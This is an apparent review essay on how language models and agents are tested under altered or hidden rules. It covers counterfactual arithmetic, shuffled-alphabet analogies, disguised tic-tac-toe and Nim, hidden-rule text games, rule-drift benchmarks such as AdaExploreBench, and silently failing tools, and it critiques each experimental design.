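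The differences between bases are better evidence of memorisation than the drop itself. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so they probably appear much more often in the model's training data. The number of extra digits doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11, since base 16 adds six digits and base 11 adds one. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 also did best on a familiar one, "drop D", which guitarists often use.

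Wu and colleagues also note that longer numbers lower GPT-4's score much more in unfamiliar bases. Going from two digits to four reduced it from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11. They see this as a sign of memorisation, but ordinary errors would produce part of the same pattern. If each column of a sum had an independent chance of going wrong, doubling the number of columns would square the score, reducing it to about 96% in base 10 and about 32% in base 11. The observed falls are steeper in both bases, so compounding errors are not the whole explanation. Still, any procedure that was less reliable in base 11 would be expected to produce a steeper fall there.

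With 16 worked examples of addition in the prompt, each spelling out the carrying, GPT-4's score rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 86.9% in base 11. The gap between base 9 and base 10 shrank from about 60 points to about 12 without any change to the weights, though Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained. The original drop therefore measured how well GPT-4 could turn a one-sentence rule into a procedure, and understated how well it could carry out the procedure once it had one. The examples also gave GPT-4 a format to imitate, so the higher scores are weaker evidence that it understood the base.

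Wu and colleagues conclude that models both reason and recite, to varying degrees. Scores under the usual and altered rules were correlated across most tasks and models, which would be surprising if models only recalled stored answers.

### Shuffled alphabets

Researchers tested the difficulty objection more directly in a dispute about letter-string analogies. In these problems, the solver sees one string change into another and makes the same change to a new string. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many such problems without examples. Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied that similar problems might be available online, and tested the models with a shuffled alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j. In that order, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", and "f z t n" becomes "f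 z t j". A solver who keeps to the ordinary alphabet would answer "f z t o".

Performance got worse, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their 136 human participants did significantly better than any of the models, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). Both pairs of critics argued that the models' earlier success had depended on similarity to the training data.

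Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suggested another explanation, that the models might understand the analogy but fail to look up the letters. To find the letter after n in a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to locate n in an arbitrary list, and language models were known to be bad at counting through lists. Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use code to look up letters. It typically wrote programs to find the letters' positions and then solved the analogies about as well as people did. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. The human comparison came from 99 participants who solved problems with steps of one letter and 97 others who solved problems with steps of two.

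The tests of GPT-4 with and without code differed in more than the code. The prompt without code allowed only the answer, while the prompt with code let GPT-4 reason at length. The sampling settings also differed, and the experimenters repeated the request when GPT-4 with code declined to answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. To isolate counting, one could allow step-by-step reasoning in both conditions and give the letters' positions in only one.

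Even so, the result is evidence against pure recall. GPT-4 usually explained the rule correctly when it got the answer right, and 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell reported. A model probably could not do this by recalling answers to problems based on the ordinary alphabet. However, Webb and colleagues reused the single shuffled alphabet that Hodel and West had already published, so the model may have seen it before. Shuffling the alphabet afresh for each problem would remove that possibility.

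The exchange shows how to handle the difficulty objection in other tasks. The experimenter identifies the extra work that the altered rule creates, such as counting, and either does that work for the model or adds the same work to the usual version. Any remaining drop in performance is better evidence that the model depends on familiar conditions.

### Renaming a game without changing it

Some alterations change only the description of a task. If a chess prompt calls the knights "horses", the legal moves and the good moves stay the same. If the prompt swaps the starting squares of the knights and bishops, different moves become legal. Only the swap is a mechanism change, so an agent should adapt its play to the swap but not to the renaming.

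The boundary between an altered task and a familiar one is not always obvious. In Wu and colleagues' logic task, a false premise might be a familiar statement about dogs with "headphones" in place of "dogs". A model could replace "headphones" with "dogs" throughout, solve the familiar puzzle and change the word back. Wu and colleagues suggest that this shortcut may explain why models did comparatively well on the task.

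Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested renaming on nine recent models by disguising tic-tac-toe. The lightest disguise replaced the markers X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. In a second version, players took turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 won. This is still tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers fit into a magic square:

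| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. A third version added 5 to each number, so the winning total became 30. The last version was a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how often each model chose an optimal move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also counted how often summaries of the model's written reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe by name.

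| Model | Ordinary game: optimal moves | Numbers plus 5: optimal moves | Numbers plus 5: game named | River story: optimal moves | River story: game named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 53.9% | 83.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 58.1% | 95.3% | 85.9% |
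| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 100% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 43.5% | 99.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% | 27.7% | 95.9% | 76.4% |

Most scores barely changed. Rada and Lisý infer that memorised positions can't fully explain how the models play. Their strongest evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which made almost no mistakes in the version with 5 added, even though it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its traces.

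The river story fits that interpretation less well. The two models that named the game least often there, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, also declined most, each losing more than 20 points. No model that named it in over 70% of traces lost more than 7 points. Nine models are too few to settle the matter, but we would expect this pattern if recognising tic-tac-toe helped the models play the story version well. The naming rates are lower bounds on recognition, because a model may recognise a game without naming it. For example, a model that identified the number game as a magic square puzzle but didn't mention tic-tac-toe would count as not having recognised it.

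Recognising the disguised game takes some ability, since the model has to infer the hidden structure from the rules. GPT-5.4 also used more tokens in the story version, about 3,600 per move compared with about 800 in ordinary tic-tac-toe. But after recognising the game, a model can translate the position into the familiar version, recall a good move and translate it back. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

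They obtained similar results with a version of Nim in which players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. One disguise turned the piles into light bulbs that players dim, another had players add stones until the piles reached fixed sizes, and a third had players help characters escape across a grid. The version with added stones was the hardest, lowering GPT-OSS 120B from 98.0% to 91.7% optimal moves, while the three strongest models stayed at 99% or above. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim in only about three quarters of their traces for this version but still played almost perfectly.

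Combining a disguise with a rule change would make recall less useful. In the number game, the winning total could change from 15 to 16. Eight triples would still win, but they would no longer match the lines of a tic-tac-toe board. With a total of 15, the number 5 corresponds to the centre square and belongs to four triples, more than any other number. With 16, no number belongs to more than three, so a model that had learned to take the centre would have no equivalent move to recall. A computer could still work out the best move in every position.

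### Altered rules and current models

Strong models can now do arithmetic in non-decimal bases. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) included a small experiment in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini solved every such problem, even when random tokens replaced the symbols.

Smaller models can still show a large drop. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained by reinforcement learning, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, scored 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary problems of varied difficulty but only 41.2% and 36.0% on problems with counterfactual rules. The study attributes the drop to recitation, based partly on the models' written reasoning. The difficulty objection applies here too, because the counterfactual problems may simply be harder.

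Written reasoning appears to help when an altered rule has delayed effects. *CTE-Bench* (2026) modifies simulated software services and asks models to predict what happens. On 37 steps where a modification took effect, DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 54.1% with its reasoning mode off and 78.4% with it on, a difference of nine steps. *CTE-Bench* describes this probe as preliminary and non-representative.

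A single attempt may also understate what a model can do. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Similar accuracy on the first attempt could go with very different chances of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Wu and colleagues took one answer per sum, so some of the failures they recorded may have been on sums the model could have solved on another attempt.

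None of these experiments repeats the eleven tasks of 2023, and the results of rerunning them would now be harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues released their code, prompts and the models' responses, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes worked sums in the same bases. A newer model may have trained on this material. New sums would prevent it from recalling individual answers, but it may still have practised base 9 addition. An experimenter who wants an unfamiliar rule has to generate one, for instance by shuffling the order of the digits at random. Even that kind of puzzle will probably become familiar in time.

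### Using a rule and discovering one

With these precautions, a stated rule change can show that a model uses a rule as given. The evidence is strongest when the model answers correctly under both the usual rule and the altered one, the two answers differ, and the problem is too new for the model to have memorized. GPT-4 met most of these conditions on some base 9 sums, and its successor, GPT-4o, met them more reliably. But most of the eleven tasks require answers rather than actions. For example, GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal but never had to choose a move and respond to the opponent's reply.

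Success also doesn't show whether the model would have detected the change without being told. The ThonPy prompt states that positions start at 1. Without that statement, an agent running its own code would have to detect that `lst[1]` returned the first item, stop assuming that positions start at 0 as they do in nearly every Python program in its training text, and correct the code it had already written. A model that answers every ThonPy question correctly could still attribute the unexpected output to a bug in its own program if it weren't given the rule. Testing for discovery requires an environment that responds to the model's actions and a prompt that omits the rule, as in text games with hidden rules.

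## Text games with hidden rules and rules that change during play

A text game can have hidden rules that the agent must discover by acting. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 such games with new rules, some of which contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not.

In SynergyCorp, the player can take 30 actions per episode to please a series of bosses. The eight kinds of action form four pairs, and each type of boss ranks the pairs differently. Some features of a boss's desk reveal the boss's type, and four others are decoys. Repeating one action makes it less effective, so the player does better by alternating within a pair.

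Success under rules like these is unlikely to come from recall, because a model that relies on what it has read about offices will choose badly. Claude Opus 5 averaged only 15% of the reference score in SynergyCorp when it had no memory of earlier episodes. So even if actions such as "steal lunch" and "buzzwords" led it to expect the absurd rules of a satire, that expectation can't have helped much.

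### Learning across repeated attempts

Ten of the games are fixed, so the agent meets the same map, recipes or characters in every episode. The other ten are reshuffled, which means that the rules stay the same but the menus, guests or bosses change between episodes. Agents play most games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten, with three independent trials of each game. They can learn only in context, from the text they carry forward.

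Li and colleagues express each score as a percentage of a reference score, which for 14 of the games is the proven maximum. They measure learning in two ways because the games differ in length. The gain is the average score in the last two episodes minus the average in the first two, with three episodes used at each end in the longer games. The slope is the change in score per episode along a fitted line. The averages below count the hardest games three times as much as the others. They come from models running in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model write files and run code as it plays.

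| Player | Best episode | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
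| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

The learning curves rise for all eleven models that Li and colleagues ran in OpenCode. To check for other causes, such as later episodes being easier, they also ran a simpler program in two versions, one that erased the record of play after each episode and one that kept it in full. The gains with the full record were +16.9 for Kimi K3, +11.4 for Opus 5 and +5.9 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with +0.3, −5.1 and −0.1 without it, so the improvement depends on the record of earlier play.

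An agent can benefit from that record without understanding the rules. The fixed games are deterministic, so it could replay its best sequence of actions with an occasional variation and keep whatever scores higher. This works much less well in the reshuffled games. In Poisoner, the player picks dishes for a king with hidden tastes. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini imitated its context, serving the dish at the top of the menu at all three banquets in three of the five episodes, although the king had rejected some of the dishes in that position. Kimi K3 instead tested what its actions led to, comparing the dishes the king had accepted. It concluded that sourness didn't matter, ruled out temperature in the next episode and went on to test saltiness.

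To measure how much reshuffling slows learning, Li and colleagues reran the reshuffled games with the same instance in every episode. Claude Sonnet 5's slope was 4.90 points per episode when the instance repeated and 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5's slope fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In the tenth episode of one SynergyCorp trial, Opus 5 read each new boss's desk, applied what it had learned about desks from earlier bosses, and matched the reference score of 137. Sonnet 5 also responded to feedback, but it tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

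Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. The average participant reached 43.6, below all but one of the 31 agent configurations. The best human score in each game averaged 84.3, above every agent, and Li and colleagues conclude that top human players outperform the agents. That comparison favors people, because they chose the best of more than 20 players after seeing the scores, while each agent's figure averages the peaks of three trials.

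Li and colleagues also suggest that people explore more. In the fixed games, the top three people repeated their actions less from one episode to the next, with an average similarity between action sequences of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents running on Opus 5. After a drop in score, these people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and the agents did so 52 times out of 238. Selecting only the most successful people weakens this comparison too, because recovering from a setback is one way to get into the top three.

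### Knowing a rule without having a strategy

In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms while obeying hidden taboos. Opus 5 discovered and wrote down that actors must not sleep next to scholars and that guests carrying lanterns must stay out of the mirror room. It then gave each guest the first room that seemed safe, which left no safe room for the last actor. In the next episode, it noted that it had to keep some rooms in reserve and changed its plan. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the revised plan is better evidence of learning than the score.

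Opus 5's problem in that first episode was planning, but a benchmark that recorded only whether the guests were safe would have counted it as a failure to learn the rules. Opus 5 had the opposite problem in GemForge, where the player fuses gems into more valuable ones. It carried out its plan competently but had stopped exploring too early. After seeing one fusion fail, it concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems" and repeated a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

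Summaries of past play can make this worse. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode. After one failed combination of jade and opal, the new instructions prohibited any fusion of that tier or the next, including untried combinations. The scores over five episodes were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The agent was following an instruction based on too little evidence, but someone who saw only the flat scores might call its behavior perseveration.

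Having the right evidence is not always enough either. Opus 5 averaged 14% of the reference score when given the full record of earlier SynergyCorp episodes, about the same as with no record. It averaged 59% in OpenCode, where it could check its plans and run calculations between moves. The software around the model clearly affects how much the model uses its experience.

Most of the hidden rules in these games never change, so the games mainly test discovery. One exception is a type of boss in SynergyCorp whose preference switches halfway to the promotion. Li and colleagues checked the logs of eleven configurations for evidence that the agent had worked out this rule, and found complete evidence only for Qwen 3.8 Max, though terse logs may omit what an agent knows.

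### A grid that shifts underfoot

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) designed a puzzle in which many things change at once. The agent moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees only the five-by-five area around it. Only two fragments start in plain form, so the agent has to get another from a "rule tile" or from a cell whose contents are undecided until the agent pays to measure it.

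The rule tile's behaviour depends on the agent's energy, which the prompt doesn't mention. When the agent has plenty of energy, touching the tile produces a key half the time. When the agent has little energy and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile turns into another hazard. Otherwise it becomes an empty square.

The puzzle changes in several ways during play:

- Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change, which alters how reliably actions work and how fast energy drains.
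- Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another square.
- After 100 steps, the agent's own abilities drift, so that it slips more often or pays more to look around.
- Hazards can spread to neighbouring squares at any step.

Five models played 50 random games on each size of grid, with all the perturbations active and some noise in what they saw.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
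|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking changes with the size of the grid. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. If a model's true success rate were 40%, its result over 50 games could easily fall between 26% and 54%.

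The low success rates are weak evidence about how well agents adapt to change, because the table has no matched games without the changes. Agents could also win quickly enough to avoid some of the changes. Among the four stronger models, successful games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so a typical win ended before the drift at step 100. GPT-5 mini's typical win on the smallest grid ended before even the first change of weather.

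Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried to isolate some of the perturbations by varying one at a time with the others switched off. The results were erratic. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the teleports came every 10 steps, but did worse when they were less frequent. They suggest that disruption can help an agent explore. However, each win rate comes from only five games, and a model that wins 60% of the time would win all five about 8% of the time and at most one about 9% of the time. They didn't vary the weather or the agent's drift in this way, although those perturbations are the closest to a change of rule.

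The agents did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved, even though the world kept changing. This doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to recheck their beliefs, because scanning reveals the map, not the chance of slipping, and so would have told them little about the weather. The changes were also partly announced, since the prompt included a warning that the world might change and the event log could record that a shift had taken place.

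### Four kinds of hidden rule and one silent change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test with a single change, and the agent has to infer when it happens and what it is. Each episode places the agent in a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. For each case, the agent sees eight numbers and chooses one of four actions, ordered from the mildest intervention to the strongest. Only three of the numbers matter. These are the rule's factors, and each pushes towards either stronger or weaker intervention.

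The hidden rule turns the factors into a quantity e. It belongs to one of four families:

| Family | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | e = b + Σ w_j x_j | A high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another |
| Conjunctive | e = min m_j | The weakest condition decides |
| Disjunctive | e = max m_j | The strongest condition decides |
| Lexicographic | e = m_j for the first decisive factor | Factors count in order of priority |

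Here x_j is factor j rescaled to run from −1 to 1, w_j is its weight, b is a constant, and m_j is the margin by which the factor passes its threshold. A factor is decisive if its margin is large enough in either direction. If no factor is decisive, the last one determines the result.

A fixed formula converts e into an intervention score s between −1 and 1. The mildest action is best when s is below −0.5, the next between −0.5 and 0, the third between 0 and 0.5, and the strongest above 0.5. The formula is set so that, before the change, each action is best in roughly a quarter of cases. The agent earns a utility of nearly 1 for a clearly right action and loses about a third of a point for a badly wrong one.

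An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases, called probes, and see what all four actions would earn on each. It then chooses actions for the batch and learns what those actions earned.

After each batch, the program deletes the cases and the chosen actions from the agent's context but leaves the earnings and the agent's own probes. The agent therefore cannot learn the rule passively from old cases, but it can still notice a change when earnings fall suddenly.

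After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without notice. One factor drops out and another number takes its place. A second factor reverses direction, so if high values used to call for stronger intervention, they now call for weaker, and vice versa. The third factor and the family stay the same. Just before the change and again at the end, the program prompts the agent to state which numbers matter and in which direction.

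### One episode of production scheduling

In one episode, the agent supervises a production line. It can keep the current sequence of orders, resequence them, authorise overtime or reroute an order to other machines. The rule is additive and at first favours stronger intervention when an order has many labour hours left, the line's output is falling and a broken machine will take a long time to recover. After batch 7, the forecast of machine downtime replaces recovery time as a factor, and rising rather than falling output favours stronger intervention.

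Before the drift, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly named all three factors and their directions. After batch 7, it probed again with a matched control it designed itself, using two cases that differed only in the output trend (−1 and +1).

The results contained the answer. Raising the trend increased what overtime would earn from −0.08 to 0.12 and reduced what resequencing would earn from 0.67 to 0.51. The ratio of the two actions' payoffs, after a simple rescaling, depends only on the intervention score:

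s = (1/8) × ln[(3u_overtime + 1) / (3u_resequence + 1)]

where u is what each action earns. This gives a score of about −0.17 with the trend at −1 and about −0.08 with the trend at +1. Under the old rule, the score would have fallen.

In the next batch, GPT-6 Sol nevertheless rerouted an order with an output trend of −10.63. Such a steep fall in output would have required strong intervention under the old rule, but the new rule required resequencing, so rerouting lost a third of a point. At the end of the episode, GPT-6 Sol correctly reported that the downtime forecast had replaced the recovery time, but it still described the output trend as having its old effect.

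GPT-6 Sol had therefore explored well enough to obtain the evidence. It detected half of the change but did not correctly infer the other half, even though its own probes contradicted the old direction.

### How the models scored

The main score is calibrated accuracy. For each case, p is the utility that the agent earned, rescaled so that the worst action counts as 0 and the best as 1. A random choice would earn b on the same scale. With both averaged over cases,

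CA = (p − b) / (1 − b)

so random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100%. Change recognition compares the agent's two reports about the rule with the three parts of the true change: the factor that left, the factor that joined and the factor that reversed. It penalises both missed and invented changes.

The last two columns show how many different cases the models probed per episode with a drifting rule and with a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues count a case twice if the agent probes it both before and after the drift. The table subtracts those repeats so that the two columns are comparable.

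| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Cases probed, fixed rule | Cases probed, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | not run | 77.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 57.0 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 12.3 | 12.4 |
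| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Accuracy over the whole episode is a poor measure of adaptation, because an agent that adapts but learns slowly can score below one that learns quickly and never adapts. Wang and colleagues choose the later cases so that the drift changes the best action for about half of them. An agent that knew the first rule perfectly from the start and never noticed the drift would choose the best action in every case before the drift and in about half the cases after it, or about 75% overall. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the strongest model, chose the best action 69.5% of the time.

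Batch-by-batch accuracy is more informative. In the first batch after the drift, the six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points. By the last two batches, they had recovered part of the loss but were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their own pre-drift levels. The partial recovery is evidence of adaptation, and the initial fall isn't evidence against it, because an agent has no reason to abandon its rule before rechecking it.

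The probe counts are further evidence of which models detected the drift, because the prompts are the same whether or not the rule drifts. GPT-6 Sol probed 35 more cases per episode when the rule drifted, so something in the feedback must have led it to explore again. The three smallest models probed almost exactly as much in both conditions and show no sign of having detected the change.

### What the comparisons isolate

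Wang and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time to find out why scores were low. They ran these comparisons on seven models but not on Gemini-3.8-Flash. Their headline averages cover six of the seven, excluding Qwen3.5-9B.

Keeping the rule fixed raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average, or 5.3 with all seven models. This difference measures the full effect of the rule change, including the need to notice it, explore again and learn the new rule, so it doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. The effect also varied greatly between models. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and only 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol.

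GPT-6 Sol scored only 62.5% even when nothing changed, and most of its shortfall came from never fully learning the first rule. Its extra probing after the drift may also have offset some of the drift's effect on its performance. Its score of 61.9% therefore should not be read as a measure of how badly it adapts.

Leaving the old cases and actions in the context raised accuracy by 9.4 points on average, or 10.3 with all seven models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason well from evidence but struggle to gather it. Another possible explanation is that agents found an old case resembling the new one and copied the action that succeeded, without working out a rule. Change recognition did not improve overall, which gives this explanation some support. GPT-6 Sol's change recognition fell from 47.6% to 44.4% while its accuracy rose by 4.7 points.

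Most agents can see what they did earlier in a task, so masking that history is an unusual handicap, and part of the gain may simply come from removing it. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost 3.9 points. It cut its probing by more than half and almost never rechecked an old case. Wang and colleagues suggest that it trusted evidence from before the drift.

Forcing the models to probe before every batch lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average. GPT-6 Luna probed three times as much and lost 2.8 points. This makes it unlikely that the agents only needed to explore more. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents choose uninformative probes, but acknowledge that they didn't measure probe quality directly.

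### How far the prompt suggests the answer

The drift is unannounced, but the opening prompt tells the agent that the rule may change and that any change will come right after a batch. It also says that if a batch scores much worse than earlier ones, either the agent's rule is wrong or the rule has changed, and the agent should consider more probing. This comes close to telling the agent how to adapt. An agent that follows the advice is responding to the consequences of its actions, but the experimenters gave it the idea of treating a drop in earnings as a sign of change.

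GPT-6 Sol's extra probing shows that it can apply this advice when the circumstances call for it, but not that it would suspect a change without the advice, as it would have to if a tool silently stopped working. Running the same episodes without the advice would show whether it does, but Wang and colleagues report no such runs.

The prompt also describes the four families, so the agent only needs to find out which known form the rule takes. This makes the first rule easier to learn, and also the new one, since the family never changes. The description does not indicate that a drift has taken place.

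Asking the agent about the rule just before the drift can't influence what it does next. The program removes the question and answer from the later context, and the weights are fixed, so the question doesn't draw the agent's attention to the rule in later turns.

The prompt tells the agent to avoid redundant probes, such as repeated or nearly identical cases, which probably hinders adaptation. Repeating an old case is the most direct way to find out whether the rule has changed, since any difference in the result must come from the rule. In the stronger models, repeating old probes correlated with better change recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.59 across GPT-6 Sol's episodes. Causation may run in either direction, because an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to recheck.

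### Exploring, detecting and using a change

An agent can score low after a rule change for three reasons. It may never have gathered evidence that distinguishes the new rule from the old one. It may have that evidence but keep its old belief, or it may know the new rule and still act badly, as Opus 5 did with the rooms in Haunted Inn.

AdaExploreBench provides some evidence that detecting a change and using it are separate abilities. When Wang and colleagues forced Qwen3.8-27B to probe more, its change recognition rose from 25.9% to 38.7%, but its accuracy rose by only one point. When they left the old cases in view, most models acted better but did not describe the change any better. An agent's choices and its description of the rule can therefore improve independently, so experimenters should measure both.

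Change recognition depends on the accuracy of the agent's report from before the drift as well as on its ability to detect change, and that earlier report is often wrong. GPT-6 Sol identified exactly the right three factors before the drift in only 38% of episodes. If it had missed the factor that later dropped out, it could not report the loss. Across all eight models, 36% of the pairs of reports were identical, possibly because the agent missed the change or because the change involved something it had never learned.

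The models correctly identified 33.5% of replaced factors (those that left or joined), but only 10.8% of reversed ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to agents failing to revise outdated beliefs. The scoring explains part of it, because a reversal counts only if the agent had the right direction both before and after the change.

Common sense may explain another part. The benchmark's designers gave each number its ordinary meaning before the drift, so falling output initially calls for intervention, as it would in a real factory. A reversal always replaces this meaning with a less natural one. When GPT-6 Sol kept the old direction for the output trend, it may have been relying on what it had learned from its probes or on what it had learned about factories in training. Running some episodes in the opposite order, with the unnatural direction first, would separate the two explanations.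 The agent would miss these reversals just as often if it were relying on its probes, but less often if it were relying on common sense.

Swapping records between models could separate exploring from the other two abilities. The experimenter would give one model the probes that another model had chosen, along with their results, and ask for the current rule. If GPT-6 Luna did well with GPT-6 Sol's probes, its problem would be choosing probes. If it did no better than with its own, its problem would be interpreting the results. Telling a model the new rule would then show how well it can use the rule without having to discover it.

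## Tools that silently stop working during a session

The agents in AdaExploreBench knew that the rule might change, but an agent working for a real user usually gets no such warning. The service behind one of its tools can fail during a session while the tool's name and description stay the same. Ye (2026) simulated this in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* by giving agents several groups of interchangeable tools and secretly changing which group worked. The design draws on two psychological tests of whether people give up a habit once it stops working.

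### Card sorting and reversal learning

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards to one of four key cards by the colour, shape or number of their symbols. Only one of these features counts at any time, and the person has to infer which from being told "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of correct matches, the experimenter switches to another feature without saying so. A person who keeps sorting by colour when shape now counts is making perseverative errors. The first error after a switch reveals the change, so *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents' Executive Function* doesn't count it as perseverative.

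Reversal learning uses fewer options but noisier feedback. *Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure* describes a version in which a person chooses between two locations on a screen. The correct location gives a coin 80% of the time and the other gives one 20% of the time. Once the person has chosen correctly on 8 of 10 trials, the locations swap. Continuing to choose the old location is a perseverative error, and going back to it after finding the new one is a regressive error.

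The right response to failure differs between the tests. In card sorting, the feedback is always accurate, so the win-stay, lose-shift rule from the mouse example is the best strategy. In reversal learning, following that rule means switching too readily, because even the correct choice fails one time in five.

Many language models do well at card sorting in text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. The four better models made mostly perseverative errors, while people made more errors of other kinds. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the best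 of ten newer models also reached the human range on text, although the comparison group had only 11 people.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models sorted only 27% to 44% of cards correctly, and their perseverative errors did not decrease as they got more feedback on a new rule. They had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

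Success at card sorting is limited evidence of adaptation, because participants in both the 120-person study and de Langis's experiment knew that the rule could change. The test is also so well known that a model could recognise it and recall the winning strategy. Ye's version gives no warning of a change and looks like office work.

### Fifteen tools that do the same job

In Ye's main experiment, the agent arranges meetings for a simulated user. A typical request is for a 75-minute meeting between Hiroshi and Lena on Tuesday morning. The agent checks their preferences, time zones and available rooms, searches for a slot, and drafts an email without sending it.

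The agent can search for slots with any of 15 tools, in three groups of five. The tools take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, and differ only in their names, such as `calendar_lookup` and `slot_window_lookup`, and their descriptions. At any moment, only one group works, and the tools in the other two return a bare failure message. Ye screened the prompts and tool descriptions for wording that favoured a group, and varied the order of the tools between runs. The agent therefore has to call tools to learn which group works.

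Each turn is a new request, and the longest runs last 90 turns. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, the program saves the session and resumes it as three separate copies:

- In the reversal, group A starts working again.
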